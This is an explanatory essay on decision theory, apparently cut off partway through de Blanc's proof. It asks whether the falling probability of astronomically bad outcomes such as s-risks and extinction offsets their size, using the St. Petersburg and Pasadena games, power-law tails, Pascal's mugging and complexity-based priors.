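# Whether the probability of an astronomically bad outcome falls fast enough to offset its size

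## The argument to be judged and the ideas it uses

An argument from astronomical stakes is based on the claim that some possible outcome is so bad that even a very small chance of it should settle what people do now. The outcome may be human extinction, with the loss of every later generation, or suffering that spreads over many planets and lasts billions of years. Philosophers discuss such arguments in decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, and in the ethics of the far future.

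The simplest version of the argument measures an outcome's severity in person-years of extreme suffering and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. Suppose a possible future contains 10^20 person-years of such suffering and has a probability of one in a billion. The product is 10^11 person-years. If a project could lower that probability by a thousandth of its value, which is one in a trillion, the project would be worth 10^8 person-years, a hundred times as much as a project certain to prevent a million.

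A doubter can answer that the true probability is a hundred times smaller, which makes the two projects equal in expected value. But the other side can point to a future a thousand times worse. Whether that reply works depends on how much less likely the worse future is. If it is a thousand times less likely, the product of probability and size stays the same, and if it is even less likely than that, the product shrinks.

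### Expected value and the St. Petersburg game

The multiplication comes from the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. Suppose a charity can fund either a clinic or a drug trial. The clinic will certainly spare patients 50 person-years of severe pain. The trial has a 1 per cent chance of sparing them 10,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100 person-years. By the rule, the charity should fund the trial, even though it will probably fail and cannot spare exactly 100 person-years.

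*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) describes two standard defences of maximising expected value. The first appeals to the long run: over enough independent choices, people who follow this rule will almost certainly do better than people who follow another. If a charity funded 500 independent trials like the one above, the chance that all of them would fail would be less than 1 per cent. This argument gives little support when the chance is one in a billion and civilisation has only one history. The second defence derives the rule from axioms about consistent preferences. The axioms guarantee that a consistent chooser's rankings fit some scale of value, but that scale need not be a plain count of person-years.

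The rule's most famous difficulty goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern form of his puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The prize doubles with each toss while its probability halves, so every possible result adds the same amount to the expected value:

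½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so the rule implies that a player should pay any finite price for one game, even though three games in four pay no more than $4. Every prize is finite, but the sum is unlimited because of the tail, the part of a probability distribution that covers the most extreme outcomes. A first head on the thousandth toss, which nobody will ever see, adds as much to the sum as a head on the first toss.

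Nicolaus remarked to his cousin Daniel that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. In their version, the prizes ran 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on. Daniel Bernoulli published his reply in 1738, translated in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He argued that money matters for its usefulness, or utility, and that a small gain is less useful the more a person already owns. For example, if a lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, a very poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price.

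If the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to present wealth, total utility follows the logarithm of wealth, which rises more and more slowly. The sum is then finite. Bernoulli calculated that the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, about four to someone with a hundred and six to someone with a thousand. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar answer in 1728. In one version, he treated every prize above 2^24 ducats (roughly 17 million) as no better than 2^24, and got a value of 13 ducats.

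Both replies rely on a fact about money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes are raised until their utility doubles with each toss. The entry suggests days in Heaven as a prize that need not lose its value as it accumulates, and days in hell are the negative counterpart. Suffering seems closer to Menger's game than to Bernoulli's, because a victim does not suffer less when 999 others are suffering too, whereas an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has 999. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports a similar asymmetry in common moral opinion, in which extra happy lives add less and less value as a population grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the one before. Anyone who wants to cap the badness of an outcome therefore needs a reason other than Bernoulli's.

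### Bostrom's 10^52 lives

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do now. DiGiovanni divides it into the claim that most of the beings we could affect are yet to come and the claim that we can predictably affect them for the better. The best-known estimate of how many there could be comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2013 passage quoted in Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Bostrom estimated that a future interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form, and then supposed that this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct.

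One per cent of 10^52 lives is 10^50 expected lives. Bostrom next imagined an action that lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The expected gain is 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives, but Bostrom states it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20. A reader pointed out the gap in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another reader confirmed the larger figure.

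The slip is a factor of ten billion, but it makes no practical difference, because with either figure the tiny reduction in risk outweighs anything anyone could do for people now alive. The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 10^52 future lives. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, puts the expected number at around 10^30, and at no less than 100 trillion (10^14) if humanity stays on Earth. With 10^30 future lives, Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth ten billion lives, which is more than the whole present population, but with 10^14 it is worth only a millionth of one life. Its value therefore depends on how much weight space settlement gets, and Newberry calls the larger estimate more speculative.

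"A very small chance" can also mean two things. The outcome may be very improbable, or it may be fairly probable and one person's effect on it very small. Tarsney compares the second case to voting. A candidate usually has a middling chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it slightly. Extinction may likewise have a substantial probability that any one project barely changes. The two cases need different evidence. Facts about the world are needed to show that the outcome is possible, but a claim to have shifted its probability by 10^-20 must rest on facts about the project, and nobody can measure an effect that small.

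### What counts as an s-risk

Applied to suffering instead of lost lives, the argument concerns s-risks, or suffering risks. Althaus and Gloor argued for prioritising these in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that discussions of existential risk group an empty future with one full of misery, though many moral views would consider one far worse than the other. DiGiovanni sorts the possible causes into side effects (such as a civilisation that runs on the labour of suffering digital minds), deliberate harm by cruel or vengeful agents, and natural processes such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Informal posts on "AI hell" are about the most extreme s-risks, in which advanced AI keeps minds in intense suffering for a very long time.

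Writers have defined s-risks in different ways. Althaus and Gloor at first defined them as events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Headaches could meet that definition. If one person in a hundred billion got an hour-long headache each year in an intergalactic utopia of 10^35 people, there would be 10^24 headaches annually, or about 10^20 person-years of pain. All the humans who have ever lived have had fewer than 10^14 person-years of life in total, painful or not.

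Max Daniel's talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), required "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", which excludes the headaches but still measures the suffering against Earth's history. A 2019 revision of Althaus and Gloor's essay instead required suffering to be "significant relative to expected future suffering", where only suffering that people might be able to influence counts.

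The revision casts doubt on an example of an s-risk that the Center on Long-Term Risk essay still gives: an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to a future in which a thousandth of 10^35 beings are miserable. Their expected number of miserable beings is then at least 10^30. The 10^25 in the example are a hundred-thousandth of that, which is hard to call significant.

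A loose definition of s-risk also makes it easy to combine the probability of one outcome with the severity of another. The term has been applied both to rare headaches in a vast utopia, which might be quite likely, and to a galaxy of torture, which might be extremely unlikely. Multiplying the probability of anything that meets the broad definition by the severity of the worst case gives a figure that corresponds to no future. The relative definition has a different problem, because it assumes that expected future suffering is finite. If the expectation is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game, no finite amount of suffering is significant relative to it, so nothing qualifies as an s-risk.

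### Three meanings of discounting

Critics often say that such remote possibilities should be discounted. Althaus and Gloor anticipate this objection and reply that astronomical suffering could come about in many ways, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. With a hundred independent routes at one in a thousand each, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent, though it could be much lower if the routes all depend on the same few preconditions. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the probability is low. It doesn't answer someone who cares less about the distant future, which is easy to miss because both views are called "discounting".

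Time discounting gives later benefits and harms less weight simply because they are later. At 1 per cent a year, a harm a thousand years away gets about 1/23,000 of the weight of the same harm today, even if it is certain to happen. The rate expresses a value judgement, not uncertainty about the facts.

Small-probability discounting is a decision rule that treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero or gives them less weight. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold in 1777. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within the next day, about one in 10,000 in mortality tables, and concluded that anyone may disregard a chance that small. Applying this threshold to the St. Petersburg game removes every result from the fourteenth toss onward and leaves an expected value of about $13. But a threshold gives different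 answers depending on how finely one divides the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than one in 10,000, yet some order always comes up. Similarly, a hundred thousand routes to disaster might each have a probability below Buffon's threshold while their combined probability is well above it.

In the remaining sense, which concerns belief, someone may give a claim a lower probability because it is so large, as most people would if a stranger promised them a trillion dollars. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, the stranger can name a stake of any size, so a fixed amount of doubt cannot offset it. Similarly, if the player thinks there is only one chance in a million that the bank will honour the St. Petersburg prizes, the expected value is a millionth of an infinite sum, which is still infinite. The doubt has to grow with the prize.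 If the player instead believes that the bank will pay a prize of $2^n with probability 1/2^n, the terms of the sum become 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to $1.

A critic can hold any of these positions without the others, and each needs its own defence. A critic who combines them has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. For example, a critic might lower the probability of a distant harm because civilisation may end first, and then choose a steeper time discount for the same reason.

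### The order of the checks

Someone judging an argument from astronomical stakes can take its parts in this order:

1. Add up the contributions of worse and worse outcomes and see whether the total settles on a finite figure. If two options both come out infinite, their expected values cannot show which is better.
2. Ask where the probabilities come from, and whether they fall as the claimed harm grows.
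3. Work out how long the outcome could last, what might end it, and whether later years should weigh less than earlier ones.
4. Compare the assumed tail with the record of past disasters, and note how far the estimate reaches beyond any data.
5. Choose a decision rule if the tail still dominates. This comes last because a harm that has already shrunk to an ordinary size under the earlier checks calls for no special rule.

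## Testing whether the sum converges

Expected harm is finite only if probability shrinks faster than severity grows, but some probabilities that do shrink faster still give an infinite total. To find the exact condition, sort the possible outcomes by size. Class 0 contains outcomes with about one person-year of extreme suffering, class 1 those with about ten, and class k those with about 10^k. If p_k is the probability that the outcome falls in class k, that class adds p_k × 10^k to the expected harm, and the whole expected harm is the sum of these products. (Treating everything between 10^k and 10^(k+1) as 10^k understates the total by at most a factor of ten, which cannot make an infinite sum look finite.)

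### How fast the products must fall

If the products level off at a millionth of a person-year, the total is infinite, because there are infinitely many classes. For the total to be finite, the products have to approach zero, so probability has to shrink faster than severity grows.

The contributions can shrink toward zero and still add up to an infinite total. Suppose class k contributes 1/k, so the first three classes contribute 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The third and fourth terms together come to more than 1/2. So do the next four terms, the next eight, and every later group that is twice as long as the one before. The total therefore eventually passes any number, but it grows very slowly. It is about 5.2 after a hundred classes, and it takes 12,367 classes to pass 10. If class k contributes 1/k^2 instead, the total never reaches 1.65.

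So probability must shrink faster than severity grows, by enough that the products have a finite sum. The extra margin can be very small compared with the severities. In class 100, where an outcome contains 10^100 person-years of suffering, the probabilities in these two examples differ only by a factor of 100. Nobody's beliefs about such outcomes are precise enough to tell 1/k from 1/k^2, so this close to the border between convergence and divergence, whether the sum converges depends on the formula someone chose for the tail.

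The test also has to use whole classes, because someone who checks one scenario at a time may find that every product shrinks towards zero and miss that the number of scenarios is growing. If class k contained 10^k scenarios and each had a product of 10^(−k), the class would still contribute 1.

### Power-law tails

In many models of extreme events, each tenfold rise in severity divides the probability by the same factor. In symbols, p_k = c × 10^(−ak), where c is a constant and a is the tail exponent. Statisticians call this a power law, or a Pareto distribution. The contribution of class k is then

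p_k × 10^k = c × 10^((1−a)k)

which grows with k if a is below 1, stays at c if a is exactly 1, and shrinks if a is above 1.

| Tail exponent a | Class 10 adds | Class 20 adds | Class 30 adds | Total up to 10^20 | Total up to 10^30 | Total with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10c | 100c | 1,000c | 482c | 4,858c | infinite |
| 1 | c | c | c | 21c | 31c | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.1c | 0.01c | 0.001c | 4.8c | 4.9c | 4.9c |

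The middle row behaves like the St. Petersburg game, in which every result adds the same amount to the expected value. The other two rows assume that probability falls with severity at similar rates. A tenfold rise in severity makes an outcome about 8 times less likely when a = 0.9 and about 13 times less likely when a = 1.1. Few people could say which of these they believe about catastrophes larger than any on record, but the expected harm is infinite when a = 0.9 and less than 5c when a = 1.1.

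If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, but any finite set of measurements still has a finite average. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that this average can vary enormously from one set to the next, because occasionally a single huge value dominates it. The average of past cases is then a poor guide to the next batch. (Newman's exponents are larger by one because they describe the probability density, not the chance of exceeding a given size.)

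Infinite-mean losses also upset ordinary ways of handling risk. Insurance pools losses so that they average out, but according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), agents who face infinite-mean losses will not share them in a market equilibrium. Financial regulators set reserves using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that this measure can be infinite for such losses, which would require a reserve no bank could hold.

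### Adding a largest possible severity

One could reply that suffering must be finite, because any civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy. If no outcome can exceed 10^30 person-years, the classes stop at k = 30 and every row of the table has a finite total.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) makes the same point about ordinary risks. A war cannot kill more people than there are in the world, and a lender cannot lose more than the loan. The expected loss is therefore finite, even when past losses suggest a tail exponent below 1. The limit cannot be estimated from the records, because nobody has observed an event near it. It has to come from other information, such as the world's population.

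A ceiling makes the sum finite, but nearly all of it may still come from outcomes just below the ceiling. With a = 0.9, the ten classes from 10^21 to 10^30 contribute 4,376c of the 4,858c total, or about nine tenths. Raising the ceiling to 10^40 multiplies the total by ten. For a = 1, the same change raises the total from 31c to 41c, and for a = 1.1 it makes almost no difference.

Anyone who accepts a tail exponent of 0.9 therefore needs a good estimate of the ceiling, and such estimates vary widely. The two large figures for future lives in the previous section, Newberry's 10^30 and Bostrom's 10^52, differ by a factor of 10^22. If the ceiling on suffering were equally uncertain, the total for a = 0.9 would be uncertain by a factor of about 160.

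How the tail ends matters less in this example. Taleb and Cirillo find that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than a smooth one, especially when the exponent is below 1. A modeller can also move all the probability above the ceiling onto the ceiling itself, which adds only about 3 per cent to the total when a = 0.9 and the ceiling is 10^30.

A ceiling also guarantees a finite total only if it is certain. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that physics limits suffering to 10^30 person-years and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory with no limit and a = 0.9. The total is still infinite, just as the expected payout of the St. Petersburg game is infinite if there is even a small chance that the bank honours every prize.

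### Sums that depend on the order of their terms

The discussion so far has covered only bad outcomes. The future may also contain very good ones, and a sum with both positive and negative terms may have no definite total, even when it appears to converge to a finite number.

The forum post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* has a short example. Outcome n has a probability of 2^(−n) and a value of (−2)^n/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, and each product is (−1)^n/n. In the order of n, the sum is

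−1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − … = −ln 2, or about −0.69

But the outcomes have no required order, so someone else could list them differently. Suppose they take four positive terms after each negative one. The first round is −1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8, or about 0.042. The second round adds −1/3 and the next four positive terms, from 1/10 to 1/16, which brings the running total down to 0.026. After the third round the total is 0.018, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so the sum in this order is 0. Both sums contain the same terms, each appearing once.

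Reordering the terms of some convergent infinite sums can change the total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity. One can reach a total of 5, for instance, by adding positive terms until the running total passes 5, then negative terms until it drops below 5, and so on. The remaining terms of each sign are always enough to cross 5 again, and the overshoots shrink because the terms do. Bernhard Riemann proved that reordering such a sum can produce any total, including plus or minus infinity. Mathematicians call these sums conditionally convergent. A sum whose total stays finite when every term counts as positive is absolutely convergent, and it has the same total in every order.

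Reversing the signs in the example gives the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced in *Vexing expectations* as a problem for decision theory. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives $2^n/n when n is odd and pays $2^n/n when n is even. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives an expected value of ln 2, or about 69 cents. Nover and Hájek imagine writing each possible payoff on its own card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same, but adding the terms in the new order may give a different value. Decision theory also cannot explain why a player should prefer the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever the coin does.

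A defender of the 69 cents can appeal to the natural order of the tosses, and *Putting Expectations in Order* argues along these lines that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. But possible futures do not come one after another. Someone could list them by severity, by date or by how likely they seem, and nothing in the futures themselves favours one list. Even in a fixed order, a sum may not converge. If the St. Petersburg prizes alternate between gains and losses, the terms are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and the running total switches between 1 and 0 for ever.

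Kenny Easwaran defended the 69 cents differently. If people decide in advance to play the Pasadena game a large number of times, their average payoff will very probably be close to ln 2, so Easwaran proposed this "weak expectation" as the value of a single game. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that the argument ignores the improbable remaining cases. Ignoring only the worst of those cases makes the game infinitely valuable, and ignoring only the best makes it infinitely bad. Ignoring both tails evenly gives ln 2, but they reply that this assumes the balance that needs defending.

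### Two heavy tails

Sprenger and Heesen also state the condition that rules out these cases. An option has an ordinary expected value if the sum of each outcome's probability times the size of its value, ignoring the sign, is finite. Equivalently, the sum over the good outcomes and the sum over the bad outcomes must each be finite.

If the bad outcomes have an infinite sum and the good ones a finite sum, the expectation is minus infinity. If both sums are infinite, the expectation is undefined. Tarsney explains that an option with a positive infinite expectation counts as better than any guaranteed finite payoff, while one with an undefined expectation cannot be compared with any such payoff.

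If the good and bad tails are equal and neither has a ceiling, the net total depends entirely on where someone stops adding on each side. Suppose both tails have an exponent of 1 and the same constant c, so that each class adds c on the good side and subtracts c on the bad side. If both tails stop at 10^30, the net total is zero. If only the good tail runs to 10^40, the net total is 10c, and if only the bad tail does, it is −10c. Making the bad tail heavier does not help, because subtracting one infinite sum from another still gives no definite result.

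Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with the Agnesi game, in which the value v has a probability density of 1/(π(1 + v^2)). Although the density is symmetric about zero, the game's expected value is undefined rather than zero, because the positive half has an infinite expectation and the negative half a negatively infinite one. By expected value theory alone, the game is therefore not better than, worse than or equal to any option, including itself. The same is true of any option that includes some chance of such a game, however small.

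### What evidence can do to the sum

If the sum does converge before someone hears a threat or an argument, what they hear cannot make it diverge. The proof in *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* takes one line. Let E be the evidence, P(E) the prior probability of receiving it, and |v_n| the size of outcome n's value. Then

Σ P(n given E) × |v_n| = Σ P(n and E) × |v_n| / P(E) ≤ (1/P(E)) × Σ P(n) × |v_n|

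The inequality holds because "n and E" cannot be more probable than n alone. If the sum on the right is finite and P(E) is above zero, the sum on the left is finite too.

In Pascal's mugging, for example, a person whose prior sum converges already believes that as threats get bigger, either strangers become less likely to carry them out or the threats themselves become rarer, fast enough to keep the sum finite. A stranger can't overcome this decline by naming a larger number.

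The new sum can still be very large. If the prior sum is 1,000 person-years and the evidence had a prior probability of one in a million, the bound is a billion person-years. A particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a probability of about 10^(−30), so the bound hardly restricts the sum when the evidence is that specific. The proof also doesn't cover a person who hears a threat and realises that the prior left out a whole kind of outcome. That person has to write a new prior, and the sum under the new prior may not converge.

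A reader of the post objected that choosing a prior to make the sum converge amounts to making up probabilities. The objection is fair if convergence is the only reason for the choice. The probabilities need independent justification because convergence is not guaranteed when severity has no upper limit. Someone can always construct a St. Petersburg game from harms by picking outcomes that are each at least twice as bad as the one before.

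Evidence can sometimes make a divergent sum converge, for instance by proving that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. But no inquiry can guarantee convergence whatever its answer. The sum before the inquiry is the average of the sums that would follow from a "yes" and from a "no", weighted by the probability of each answer. If that average is infinite, at least one of the two sums must also be infinite.

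### Existence, dominance and the effect of an act

The sum can converge even if the tail contributes most of it. Neither convergence nor the tail's share determines how much a given act would change the sum.

Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, suggests measuring dominance by the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. One possible threshold is half. If suffering follows a power law with an exponent a above 1, the worst fraction P of outcomes accounts for a share P^((a−1)/a) of the total, by a formula Newman derives for wealth. The worst 1 per cent then account for about two-thirds of the total when a = 1.1, and about a fifth when a = 1.5. Their share exceeds half when a is below about 1.18.

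So a tail can dominate a sum that converges, but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes need not be astronomical. With a = 1.1, they begin at only about 66 times the smallest severity in the distribution, and all the classes from 10^20 upward together contribute 1 per cent of the total. A person could accept that the tail dominates here and still reject an argument that relies on outcomes of 10^20 person-years or more.

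Baumann thinks that the amount of future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. The logarithm of suffering would then roughly follow a bell curve, so suffering itself would be roughly lognormal. Every lognormal distribution has a finite mean, so the sum would converge under this model. The share of expected suffering that comes from the worst outcomes depends on the distribution's spread. If the natural logarithm of suffering has a standard deviation of 2, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contribute about 37 per cent of the total, and at 3 they contribute about 75 per cent. Baumann finds only moderate support for the view that the worst cases dominate, and notes that some of the apparent inequality between futures may come from uncertainty about questions such as the size of the universe.

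An act's effect is the sum of the changes it makes to the expected harm in each class. In the table's row for a = 0.9, with the ceiling at 10^30, a project that lowers the probability of each of the ten worst classes by a millionth of its value reduces expected harm by about 0.004c. A project that lowers the probability of every milder class by 1 per cent reduces it by about 4.8c, roughly a thousand times more, although those classes hold only a tenth of the expected harm. Whether real projects have effects like these is an empirical question that can't be settled from the shape of the tail.

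The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that the tail may contain many different scenarios. In a standard collection of American English texts, for example, just 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half of all the words used. But a plan to deal with 135 separate causes of suffering would still be broad. Work that helps a little against many of them could do more than work that concentrates on the one that looks worst.

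An act can also have a finite effect when the total expected suffering is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Mark Colyvan to compare two options by taking the difference between their outcomes in each possible state of the world, multiplying it by the state's probability and adding up the results. By this rule, an act that spares 100 person-years of suffering in every possible future is worth 100 person-years, even if the expected suffering remains infinite. But in the unlimited case with a = 0.9, an act that lowers every p_k by 1 per cent has an infinite effect, because the difference is 1 per cent of an infinite sum. An act that lowers every p_k by 2 per cent is better, but its effect is also infinite.

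## Setting probabilities by simplicity, and why the sum then diverges

Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief, offers a way to set probabilities that wasn't chosen just to make the sum converge. Computer scientists have a precise version, which applies to any claim a computer could model and assigns much lower probabilities to complicated claims. But a claim about a very large harm can be very simple, so its probability may not be low enough to offset the harm's size. If harm has no upper limit, the expected value under this rule is usually infinite or undefined.

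### The complexity penalty

The rule treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations it predicts. The length of the shortest such program is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. If that length is n bits, the hypothesis gets a prior (its probability before considering the evidence) of about 2^(−n). Each extra bit halves the prior, a reduction called the complexity penalty. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that these priors add up to no more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Ray Solomonoff proposed the approach in 1964 as a general method of prediction.

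In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, considers a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe and so starts with a probability of about one in a million. Raising it to roughly even odds takes evidence that is 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Such evidence is easy to get. Anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing that a sequence came up whose probability beforehand was one in 1,048,576.

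The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it (an idealised computer that can imitate every other). Switching machines changes all lengths by at most a constant, the length of the instructions for imitating the other machine. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so two machines can give the same claim very different probabilities. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. In this account, the method learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some share of the probability, whether or not anyone describes the shares in terms of short programs. Expected harm diverges for the same reason, because every computable hypothesis gets some probability, so choosing a different machine does not help.

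### The mugger's threat

Yudkowsky introduced the difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger claims to have magic powers from outside the computer simulation we supposedly live in, and threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you pay five dollars.

Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the first operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the second, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. The mugger's number has four arrows. Nobody could write out its digits, but a very short program could compute it, given enough time and memory.

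Yudkowsky concedes that the threat is more complex than it sounds. A full description would have to include the world outside the simulation, its computers, and the mugger's connection to them, and each detail adds bits, which lowers the probability. But even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would hardly change 3↑↑↑↑3.

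The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A standard reply is that we can imagine other gods who would punish the believer, and since all the stakes are infinite, they seem to cancel out. A reader of the 2007 post replied similarly that refusing to pay might just as easily save the victims, and that typing random letters might also kill a vast number of people in some outer world. But finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match almost perfectly. The mugger's words are slight evidence about what the mugger will do, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, any ordinary difference between the two probabilities is enough to decide whether to pay.

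### Three sizes of stake

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retells the story with a much smaller number. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep this promise is one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that he would find that much harder to believe.

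The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10^16. He values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10^16 happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 10^18, which gives an expected gain of 99 days after subtracting the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. The offer works because Pascal has agreed to a single probability for promises of every size.

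Under the complexity penalty, the offer of 10^18 days from Bostrom's mugger is worth less than one day in expectation if the story behind it takes more than about 60 bits to specify. *Pascal's Muggle* compares this offer with two larger ones, a googol lives (10^100) and a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros).

| Stake | Complexity that would offset it |
|---|---|
| 10^18 happy days | about 60 bits |
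| A googol lives | about 332 bits |
| A googolplex lives | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

A computer stores 42 letters of plain text in 336 bits. A formal description of another universe, its laws and the mind of someone there who wants five dollars would surely be longer, so the penalty also offsets the offer of a googol lives. But to offset a googolplex lives, the description would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). The mugger's story is the same except for the number, and "googolplex" takes just a few more bits to define than "googol".

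Yudkowsky therefore thinks that ordinary claims about the universe within range of our telescopes do not cause this problem. Bostrom's 10^52 future lives are well inside that range, and a complexity penalty of about 173 bits would offset them. But someone who applies the penalty consistently must also include larger universes in the sum, because it gives every computable universe a probability above zero.

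### How slowly the prior falls

This prior falls more slowly with the size of the harm than the power laws of the previous section. Suppose the hypothesis that a hidden power will inflict 10^k person-years of suffering takes m bits to describe, apart from k but including all the observations so far. Standard codes can write any whole number up to a million in at most 28 bits, so outcomes of about 10^1,000,000 person-years have a prior of at least roughly 2^(−m−28). Even if m is a million bits, which would cut the prior by a factor of about 10^301,030, these outcomes add more than 10^698,000 person-years to the expected harm.

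For larger k, the code length grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of k, so the probability of class k falls only slightly faster than 1/k, but its severity is 10^k. The complexity penalty therefore gives a far heavier tail than the power law with an exponent of 0.9, for which expected harm was already infinite.

Daniel Bernoulli's method of taking the logarithm of the stakes does not solve this problem. If the disvalue of an outcome is the logarithm of its person-years, a harm of 10^k person-years counts only as k, but the mugger can choose a googolplex, whose logarithm is a googol, or a number whose logarithm is a googolplex. Peter de Blanc proved that the problem remains for every computable scale without an upper limit, however slowly it rises.

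### De Blanc's proof

The proof relies on how much a short program can do. The busy beaver function BB(n) is the longest time a Turing machine of size n can run before it halts, when started on a blank tape. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules.) *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes that BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. The Busy Beaver Challenge wiki page *BB(6)* gives the rules of the record machine of size six, found in June 2025, in a line of 41 characters. Its table of rules has twelve entries with 28 possible forms each, so 58 bits are enough to specify the machine, which gives it a prior probability of about 3 × 10^(−18). Yet BB(6) has so many digits that carving one into every atom in the universe would make no measurable progress toward writing it out, according to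 Quanta Magazine (2025).

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that can enter a whole number into an unknown environment and get a whole number back. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable environment that fits the results so far. The proof assumes that the prior of each hypothesis is at least as large as some positive number that a computer could work out from the hypothesis's program. The complexity penalty meets this condition, because any program's length gives such a number. The proof also assumes that the utility of the outputs is unbounded in size, in a way that a computer could verify.

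1. Number all the programs that take a whole number and return one. Let B(x) be the largest result that any program from 0 to x gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never halt.

2. For every computable function f, B(x) is larger than f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose this were false for some f. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can make use of its own number in the list, so there is a program p that returns F(p). But program p is one of the programs from 0 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

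3. Turn each program n into a hypothesis about the environment. For the inputs already tried, the hypothesis repeats the observed results. For any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the number that program n returned. The search succeeds because utility is unbounded. If program n is the one that gave B(j), the new hypothesis fits all the data and yields a utility of size B(j) or more.

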